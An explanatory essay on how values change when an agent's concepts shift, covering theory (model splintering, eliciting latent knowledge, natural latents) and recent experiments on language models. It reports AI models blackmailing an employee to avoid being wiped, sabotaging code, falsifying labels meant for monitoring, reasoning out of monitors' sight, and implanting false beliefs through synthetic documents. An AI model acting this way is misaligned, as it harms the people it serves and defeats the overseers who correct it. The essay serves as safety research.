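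Consistency alone doesn't favor this rule. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values particle motion, and neither wants to become the other. Yudkowsky argues to people who are still undecided that they had no right to expect physics to match their intuitive picture of the world, so a mismatch is a poor reason to stop valuing things.

The default rule is harder to apply when one word covers several things. People might have valued the "heat" of chili peppers together with the heat of a fire. Once they learn that the two are physically different, they have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Consent raises the same difficulty. When Maria clicked "approve" herself, the approval and her agreement were a single event. Now there is an approval without her agreement, and the default rule doesn't determine which of the two should be valued as consent.

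Yudkowsky treats a value differently if it came from a theory based on a factual mistake. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that this fluid made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, that person can go back to their original liking for warmth and rebuild from there. They shouldn't look for the nearest substitute for caloric, such as electricity. Yudkowsky finds the same response appealing for someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. Phelps-Roper seems to have gone back to her compassion in this way.

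Going back can also discard too much. Yudkowsky points out that people aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and may have arrived at this principle partly through false beliefs. Fred Phelps, for example, would have had to throw out his support for civil rights along with everything else he drew from scripture. Yudkowsky leaves open how many such principles to keep.

In the booking example, the designers assumed that whoever approves a request is the person it affects, which is no longer true. A person could go back to the reason consent mattered, which is that people should control what happens to their belongings. On that basis, hiring the van is probably fine and selling the piano isn't. But the system can reason this way only if it has that concern as well as the instruction. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that right and wrong come from an all-knowing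 hive queen. When they learn that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier value to go back to. A system given only the instruction would be in the same position.

### Noticing when a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, concentrates on detecting the problem, which he calls "model splintering". A concept usually stands for several features that occur together, and when they stop doing so, it is no longer clear what the concept applies to. Honor, for example, used to combine reputation, chastity, personal integrity and a readiness to take revenge, and people in many societies would have thought of these as one thing.

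Armstrong describes a model by its features, the situations it covers, and the probabilities that connect them. A finer model adds features. If we ignore the new features, each new situation e* turns back into an old one, q(e*). A new reward function R* is a possible extension of the old one, R, if the two agree wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Many functions usually pass this test. Suppose a robot has learned to count certain objects and has seen only red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs. It could be counting red things, smooth things or cubes. The totals are the same until the robot sees a red, furry cube.

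The reward has splintered if its simple extensions disagree about situations that can occur. The test is limited to simple extensions because some contrived extension will always disagree, such as counting every red object except one. Armstrong has no exact measure of simplicity, so the test depends on someone's judgment about which extensions are natural.

Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman call extending a concept to a new model "concept extrapolation". A system that detects splintering can ask a person which extension is right. It can also be cautious and choose the action whose lowest score across the extensions is highest. For the booking system, the extensions might look like this.

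| What "the user's consent" could mean | Hire the van? | Sell the piano? |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever sent the request approved it | Yes | Yes |
| Maria gave someone authority over decisions of this kind | Yes | Unclear |
| Maria would agree if someone asked her | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Maria knows about this action and has agreed to it | No | No |

As long as Maria clicked "approve" herself, these interpretations all gave the same result. If the system now acts only when every interpretation allows it, it will refuse both requests. Maria would have to approve each step of the move, which would be about as much work as organizing it herself.

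Armstrong suggests asking people mainly when the extensions disagree, because their attention is limited. If the system asked Maria once whether her agents may make bookings for her, her answer would settle the request about the van and many later ones. But if the system sends the question to "the user", the removals agent will receive it and reply instead of Maria. The system can rely on that reply only if an agent can consent on Maria's behalf, which is what the system was trying to find out.

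A series of small changes can also hide the splintering. Suppose the counting robot at first records only color, and keeps counting red objects as it meets objects of many kinds. When it later starts recording shape too, "red" still seems the obvious interpretation because the robot has just been counting red objects. Comparing its new model with its original training would show that "cube" fits equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the one in which the system learned its goal. Otherwise, the booking system might accept approvals from Maria's agent, then from that agent's contractor, then from the contractor's contractor, without ever detecting a large change.

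Asking people won't always help. Armstrong thinks the question of whether a being without a sense of identity could be happy currently has no answer, so people would be choosing an answer, not reporting a preference they already had. A commenter on his proposal warned that measures of uncertainty can prevent many failures, but nobody should expect them to detect every one in time.

### Getting facts out of an unfamiliar model

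People can give useful answers only if they know what is going on, and an AI system with very different concepts may be unable to tell them. The Alignment Research Center's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is about this problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call one part of it "ontology identification", or finding out how the concepts in an AI system's model correspond to human ones.

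The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People rate these predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to good ones. But some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The goal is therefore to train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

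People can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's variables into human concepts, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a person would be wrong, which is when people most need the reporter.

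Harder training cases don't solve this. One person could operate the vault to fool others and then supply the correct answers, or AI assistants could help people understand more of what they see. In either case, a reporter that simulates a better-informed person would still pass. In the extreme, if people adopted whatever model predicts best, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they couldn't answer the question either.

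Christiano and colleagues also considered favoring simpler reporters. A human simulator must contain a full human model of the world, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so this preference favors the translator if the predictor's model is small. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even finding the number of people in a room may take a very complicated calculation, and at some point simulating a person becomes simpler than translating. Penalizing reporters that compute for a long time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of training data might overcome it.

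The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Christiano and colleagues applied a strict standard, rejecting a method as soon as they could describe one coherent case in which it would fail, however unlikely. A method they rejected isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work in most cases in practice.

Suppose someone asks a reporter whether Maria has agreed to sell her piano. A human simulator would say yes, because an auditor reading the booking log would see "approved by user" and conclude that she had. A direct translator would say no, provided the system's model includes the fact that she hasn't agreed. But Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with clear answers, and whether "the user" consented isn't one of them. Even a perfect reporter could establish only what Maria knew and said, and someone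 would still have to decide whether that counts as consent.

### When two models must share a variable

A translator can exist only if the human concept can be calculated from the system's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions that guarantee this. A latent variable is something a model does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations, as temperature explains the behavior of a gas.

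A simple example is two newspapers that both print the result of last night's football match and otherwise have nothing in common. The result meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the result, reading one paper tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can learn the result from either paper alone.

In symbols, if X₁ and X₂ are the contents of the papers and Λ (lambda) is the result, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

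Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the papers. Each has a latent variable that fully explains why the papers are related, so both variables satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof has two directions. Bob's variable accounts for everything the papers have in common, so if Alice's variable can be read from either paper alone, Bob's must contain it. For example, Bob's variable may also include who scored and when, but it must include the result. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable can be calculated from any variable Bob could use. Bob could use the entire first paper or the entire second, because each trivially explains the connection. So it must be possible to read Alice's variable from each paper alone, which is redundancy.

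Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Both batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

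The guarantee applies only when the observations have a natural latent, and some sets of observations have none. The agents must also agree in their predictions about the relevant observations, but systems often change their models because the new one predicts something different. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

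For consent, the two observations could be the booking log and what Maria says when someone asks her a week later. While she clicked to approve requests herself, either one would show whether she had agreed. Suppose she agrees to half of all requests, remembers perfectly, and the log is wrong 1% of the time in each direction. The log then leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether she agreed. If her agents start approving requests and the log is wrong 30% of the time, it leaves 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. The log alone no longer shows whether she agreed, so redundancy has failed, and a new model may no longer contain anything that corresponds to the old concept.

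The fact that somebody issued an approval may still be a natural latent, because it appears in both the booking log and the removals agent's records. A system that looked for the most stable concept could settle on this one, even though it doesn't protect Maria. Being a natural latent is good evidence that a concept will translate, but not that it is worth keeping.

### Making room for new possibilities

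The booking system must also decide how likely it is that an agent approved something without telling Maria, a possibility it had never considered. Reverse Bayesianism, the ratio-keeping rule that Pettigrew criticized, is meant for this kind of discovery. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive it from assumptions about how people choose. When people discover new possibilities, the old ones give up probability in proportion to what they had:

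π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′)

Here s and s′ are two old possibilities, π is their probability before the discovery and π* their probability afterwards. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the rest gain probability in proportion. Under this rule, a discovery adds new possibilities and the old ones lose probability in proportion. One of Karni and Vierø's examples is syphilis, which Europeans discovered as a new consequence of sex after the voyages to America. If Europeans had followed the rule, the discovery would not have changed how likely they thought one familiar disease was compared with another.

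Suppose the booking system receives an approval. It thinks there is a 90% chance that Maria agreed and a 10% chance that a thief is using her account. Acting is worth 1 if she agreed and −5 if there is a thief, and doing nothing is worth 0. On average, acting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the system acts. It then learns that an agent may have approved the request without telling her, and gives this a probability of 50%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other two probabilities fall to 45% and 5%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. If acting on an agent's approval alone is worth u, then acting is now worth

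0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) + 0.5 × u = 0.2 + 0.5u

The system should act only if u is above −0.4, but the rule doesn't supply u or the 50%. Karni and Vierø accept that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't predict people's initial probabilities either.

The 1 and the −5 stay the same because Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery never changes how people rank gambles on outcomes they already knew about. This assumption is reasonable for someone who learns of a new disease, but much less so for someone who loses their religion. That person may stop valuing prayer, which they already knew about.

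In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) let people assign a value to outcomes they can't yet describe. A designer could make a system cautious by giving such outcomes a low value. Once the system knows that agents can approve things for Maria, though, it can describe that outcome, which then needs a value of its own.

### Replacing several values with one

A system's values might also change without its designers intending it. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), is named for one way this could happen, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, because utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism.

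Systematization, in which a broader value replaces narrower ones, may discard part of what it replaces. Someone who values honesty for its own sake could become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it is useful, and start lying whenever a lie would help. Ngo worries that an AI system that values emotional connections with people, or values appearing trustworthy, might similarly come to value influence over them. Systematization can also be harmless or even helpful. For example, a system that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions.

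Suppose the booking system values consent, following instructions and saving its users money, and comes to treat all three as ways of giving users what they want. It then treats Maria's consent only as evidence of what she wants. If it is 95% sure that she would rather save money than keep her piano, it will sell the piano without asking. It may well be right about her preference, but she can no longer refuse. The change would be hard to notice before a case like this, because in most earlier cases people had approved the things they wanted.

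Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which a value becomes narrower. If every example of consent during fine-tuning was a click on a button, "consent" could come to mean the click, which the removals agent can produce itself.

It is unclear how strong these tendencies would be. One commenter objected that an agent that values several things has no reason to replace them with the single principle behind them. The agent could instead use the principle as a shortcut and keep checking the results against its original values. Ngo replied that the original values often don't determine what to do, especially when they conflict, so there may be nothing definite to check against. This is a good reply in a case like the piano, where the old idea of consent doesn't give an answer. But, as another commenter suggested, an agent could also deal with conflicts one at a time by adding exceptions to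 its old values.

Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because large neural networks have less need to simplify than human brains. He agrees the whole account is speculative, but researchers can test parts of it by giving a language model new knowledge or new tasks and measuring whether its values change.

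## What happens to AI models' values when their knowledge or tasks change

A language model is a large neural network that first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It has no utility function that researchers could read before and after its knowledge or tasks change, so "values" here means stable patterns in what it chooses and writes. If a model protects people's private data across many unrelated situations, privacy is one of its values, whether or not anything inside it resembles caring.

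The booking system's concept of "the user" no longer fit once agents began sending approvals that Maria knew nothing about. If Maria had switched from a website to a phone app, the system would have kept its old concepts in a new setting. Training can also teach a model a new habit, or a new fact that fits its old categories. Only a change in the categories themselves is an ontology shift in the strict sense, and most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 changed something else. Researchers can't directly list a language model's categories, so even the claim that they stayed the same is usually an inference.

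### The same model in a different setting

The easiest way to measure a model's values is to ask about them, as Schwartz's questionnaire does with people. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) compared models' answers to such questions with their choices in dilemmas. The researchers sorted the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models into 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has exaggerated how well an experimental drug works. A model that chooses to report this puts truthfulness above protecting terminally sick children, who would then lose the drug. The researchers used each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas to rank the 16 values.

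They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values matters more. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers and first in their choices. Across all 16 values, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, but with so few values, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. So the answers didn't predict the choices, but there is no good evidence that the two were opposed.

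Those choices were still only answers about what the model would do. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models as they carry out tasks as agents, using software tools in 394 simulated environments. Each task contains a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention. Another model scores the agent's steps using checklists that psychologists have reviewed. When four models were given the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, their value priorities differed strikingly between the two formats.

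Their theorem about this difference adds little. It shows that a model's values as a chatbot and as an agent always match only if the model always behaves the same way in both settings. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

An AI agent runs in a harness, software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it step by step. Dong and colleagues tested three models in four harnesses each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh among the Schwartz values in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. The effect also depended on the model. Under OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness fell from 5.96 to 3.29, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 4.18 to 7.67.

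Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as switching to a different model family. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the harnesses' effects on single values against differences between models' averages over many values, and averages vary less. The harnesses moved a model's score on a single value by more than 1 point in 74% of cases and by more than 2 points in 26%. On an inventory of everyday values, the highest and lowest of 14 models differed by an average of 2.4 points on a single value. But 14 models will usually be further apart than four harnesses just because there are more of them, so the conclusion may still be roughly right.

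The researchers then tried to make the models rank the five moral foundations in a new order. With an ordinary prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 of the five in exactly the intended position, compared with one for a random order. With a "skill", a set of instructions embedded in the harness, the average was 3.7. That figure uses each model's best result from three harnesses, but the best of three random orders would average only about 1.8, so the skills clearly had an effect.

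The same trained network ran in every harness, so the models' concepts did not change, but their pattern of choices changed with the setting. This makes it hard to tell whether new knowledge has altered a model's values, because a difference between two measurements may come from the tools or the wording of the task.

Different tests can also use the same word for different things. The leading models in Chiu and colleagues' study all ranked privacy first or second, yet 13 of the 14 models in *Agent-ValueBench* ranked it last or next to last among 14 everyday values, and the other ranked it 12th. The two studies tested mostly different models, but they also used "privacy" differently. In *Agent-ValueBench*'s inventory of everyday values, it means having time to oneself, while the dilemmas in Chiu and colleagues' study are mainly about people's data.

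One of Chiu and colleagues' comparisons is more directly relevant to concepts, because it ranks models' values separately for actions that affect people and actions that affect other AI systems. Across ten models, privacy ranked an average of 5.9 places higher, and justice 6.9 places higher, when the action affected a person. The models presumably learned about both values mostly from cases that involve people, and it isn't clear what privacy would mean for an AI system. More capable models ranked values more similarly in the two cases (the correlation between capability and similarity was 0.85). The comparison shows how models extend old values to a new kind of being, but not what happens when a model first acquires the concept of that being, because all ten already had the concept of an AI system.

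Model size gives some indirect evidence on the same point. Larger models can represent finer distinctions, so if richer concepts reordered values, large and small models should have different priorities. In most model families, priorities were similar across sizes, including in Llama 3.1, whose largest version is about 50 times the size of its smallest. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 were among the exceptions, which may reflect differences in training. Giving models more time to reason also made little difference to their priorities.

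### Making a model believe something false

Researchers can also change what a model believes without changing its setting. The best-tested method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and another model trains on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The claims ranged from invented recent news to the idea that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

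One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that had only memorized this might repeat it when asked about cakes but not use it in other tasks. The researchers therefore asked the models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Models trained on the documents usually reasoned as if the claim were true, as did models that received the claim in a carefully written prompt.

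The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the claims. They told models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticize a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents mostly defended it, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

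The most implausible claims were an exception. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model still had the old belief as well as the new one, and which one it used depended on the question.

The researchers also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using a network's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, which contradicted nothing in that data. Catching a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked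 up on odd features of the synthetic documents.

These models acquired new facts that fit their old categories. A model that gets the baking temperature wrong still has the concepts of cakes, ovens and temperature. A worldview also includes connected systems of beliefs and beliefs about what is right. Slocum and colleagues note that many safety applications may need one or the other, whereas they implanted isolated facts.

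Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag, so that it would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. By "believe" they mean that the model acts on the fact as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These beliefs held up less well under pressure than beliefs trained separately for each fact.

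Researchers could use such a model to see how it behaves when convinced that nobody is testing it. Preliminary attempts with a small model were uninformative, because small models often already acted as if they believed an ordinary prompt.

A side effect of the older method may matter more for ontology. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to classify things as real or fictional. The list included real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and invented names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from unreal ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. This is the closest of the belief experiments to an ontology shift, because the training affected which things a model treats as existing. But no category disappeared or split, and we don't yet know whether a model's values change along with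 its sense of what is real.

### When a model learns to assert what it doesn't believe

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) changed facts and then measured how models behaved on unrelated topics. They started from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on harmful data in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can start to give harmful or deceptive answers about almost anything. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether the data has to be harmful to cause this.

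Researchers generated wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3.6-27B on each level. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, about 4% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst mathematics. The models still retained the correct facts. They wrote false answers in their own words, but gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

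Developers are unlikely to train a model on nonsense, but they do update models with new facts. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers chose 12 facts that the model was confident about from Wikipedia's record of current events, and trained it to assert the opposite of one fact at a time. They generated training answers for each falsehood in two ways. In the first, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions and descriptions before training.

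Among copies trained on the first kind, those that still believed the true fact more strongly, as measured by a probe, were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96, excluding a fact about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern. Data from a coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. If both kinds were equally harmful, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

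Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. Another possibility is that the model learned to imitate a liar. The answers came from a model instructed to deceive, and traces of the deception may have remained after the researchers removed the instruction. This would help explain why the story-based data did less harm even when the remaining belief in the truth was equally strong. However, a measure of eight character traits detected about the same amount of dishonesty in both datasets, so any traces would have to be subtle.

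Either way, developers would find the problem hard to spot in advance. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a second model that judged harmfulness flagged at most 1.2%. The same two methods caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

The model's concepts stayed the same here too, since the false facts were about familiar kinds of things. A belief changed, or only a habit of asserting it, and then behavior in general. The experiment measured how often answers were misaligned, not how the model ranks its values. More importantly, none of the facts was a reason for any value. A person who stops believing in God loses a reason to keep the Sabbath, but a model that comes to believe a false news story loses no reason to be honest. Neither Villegas-Suarez and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues ran a direct test, which would remove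 the factual basis of one particular value and then measure that value.

### Teaching a model reasons

Developers more often try to change a model's values directly. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, its model Claude works as an agent that reads a company's email. Claude learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes tried to blackmail him.

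*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of fiction about dangerous AI. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on the character it had learned to play.

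They then tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
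| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior achieved little when the examples didn't include reasons. Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, although the advice was much less like the test, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behavior than the models trained on dilemmas like the test.

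As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, training on the advice led to a 19% rate of misaligned behavior, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than the advice format.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In the blackmail scenario, training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content.

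It is harder to say what changed inside these models. The advice data most likely taught a habit of reasoning about ethics that the model then applied elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues meant the documents and stories to go further and change what the model expects an AI to be like. This is closer to revising a concept, although the model already had the category "AI" and kept it, with different associations. The models also hadn't fully taken on the character that the documents described, since they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

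Other researchers have found similar effects with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behavior broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data. On one of OpenAI's open models, the training improved behavior in areas it hadn't covered and made the model harder to corrupt with prompts asking it to play a bad character. Results on other models were much weaker. The researchers suspect their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

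Successes like these may be the exception. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found an example of poor generalization. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

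Narrow training can have broad effects, both good and bad, or almost none. One explanation is that the effects spread when training changes the character a model plays. Some of the research that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues review supports this for bad behavior. Models trained on different kinds of harmful data changed internally in nearly the same direction, and one team found that a "toxic persona" inside a model predicted how misaligned the model would become. If this explanation is right, a model can start behaving quite differently in almost every situation without changing its picture of the world.

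### Whether the new behavior lasts

A model's training usually continues after the stage a researcher wants to study, and the later training may undo what the model learned in that stage. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and all four continued to improve.

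That was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. In a harder test, the training would reward something unrelated, such as writing code that passes its tests, or something that conflicts with the earlier lesson. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In a separate project, Anthropic used AI systems to find ways of correcting alignment failures, and says it didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

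Bad behavior can also persist when it seems to be gone. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and others of models with emergent misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the models looked normal in general tests, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original harmful data. The harmless training had changed which prompts triggered the misbehavior without removing the tendency.

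In these cases, a model appears to return to an earlier value or belief because the old pattern was there all along. Claude fell back on older expectations about AI when it had tools and an unfamiliar name, and the model with the false law of gravity returned to the true one when it had to criticize a text. In both cases, a change of setting was enough, without new training or concepts. A test can therefore show that a value has changed in the situations it covers while the old value still guides the model's behavior in others.

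Such tests may also become less informative. Most score what a model writes or does, and some also use its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an older model's. If more of the reasoning is unwritten, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a model has reinterpreted a value or has only learned what to write about it. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more work into methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

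## Which lessons carry over from people to AI systems

AI researchers disagree about how much the way people's values change can teach them about AI systems. The comparison is tempting because researchers can't yet observe a model's values directly.

### The dispute over human evidence

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that their field was neglecting people, its best example of minds that care about things in the world. One of the field's standard problems is how to build a mind that cares about something simple, such as diamonds, and keeps caring when its model of the world changes. Researchers had often approached this through theoretical designs such as AIXI, but there may be no workable way to make AIXI care about diamonds. Some people do care about them, so some process in their brains and lives must produce that concern, even if nobody understands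 it yet. Turner also expected the first generally intelligent AI systems to form values much more as people do over a lifetime than as AIXI would.

Turner and Pope wanted to know which steps in human learning produce a value, and whether AI training could include similar steps, just as the principles of bird flight also work for aircraft that lift far more than any bird can. They weren't arguing that AI systems will turn out well because people mostly do. Studies of people who leave a religion mostly record results, such as a lower score on tradition, and seldom show the steps that led to them. These studies can suggest what to look for in AI systems, but they are weak evidence that we will find it.

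The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the theory that Turner and Pope later developed, in which people learn most of their values, starting from a few crude innate rewards. *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022) cites an analysis of twin studies covering more than 14 million pairs and traits ranging from metabolism to social values. On average, genetic differences explained about 49% of the variation between people, and growing up in the same family usually explained very little. If genes shape values that directly, an AI system that copied only the human learning process might miss something essential.

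However, heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people, not how a trait develops. If some people's genes make them enjoy novelty more, they may learn to value self-direction, and that value would be both learned and heritable. One of the theory's two developers replied to Miller that their own rough guess was also about half. Miller's evidence is a bigger problem for studies of leavers. Religious parents pass on genes as well as a religious education, so some of what looks like a lasting effect of that education may be inherited.

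The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more specific objection in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He argues that human morality depends heavily on what he calls Approval Reward, a brain signal that makes people feel good when others think well of them. It also responds when they merely imagine what a friend would think, so they can take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching. Byrnes doesn't think ordinary rewards would have this effect. If someone secretly rewarded a robot whenever they noticed it following a rule, he expects the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rule, not to value the rule itself.

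The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is still a hypothesis. If Byrnes is right about it, AI systems that learn mainly from rewards will lack it unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models are a partial exception because they learn from human text and so imitate some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces in people. Byrnes doesn't know whether more powerful models would still do this.

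Byrnes's argument also applies to how an AI system would respond to changes in its own values. People usually accept such changes, at least in themselves. Byrnes thinks this is because they want to have the desires their friends and idols would admire, which can include new ones. A system without Approval Reward that wanted to cure cancer would try to keep that goal, because without it the system might stop working on a cure. Its goals could still change in an ontological crisis, but it would have no reason to welcome the change.

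People may not have a method worth imitating. They tend to keep their values tied to an everyday model of the world, and Wei Dai doubted that this would work in a world with copied minds and group minds. The findings about people are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses to test on AI systems, especially language models, which have learned so much from people.

### Values with several supports

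Belgians who had left their religion had largely stopped valuing tradition, which depends partly on belief in God. They still rated benevolence highly, which people have many other reasons to value. This fits the idea that a value lasts longer if people have several reasons for it, though experiments on political opinions gave mixed results. A similar hypothesis for AI is that when one reason for a value turns out to be false, a model with several unrelated reasons will keep more of that value than a model with only one.

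A person's values have different kinds of support, which may be why one support can fail without the others. A woman who stops believing in God may still be upset when she sees hungry people, and her friends may still expect her at the food bank on Saturday. A model's reasons for its values are all text, and often another model wrote all of it for the same round of training. The model may learn these reasons as a package, so that evidence against one weakens them all.

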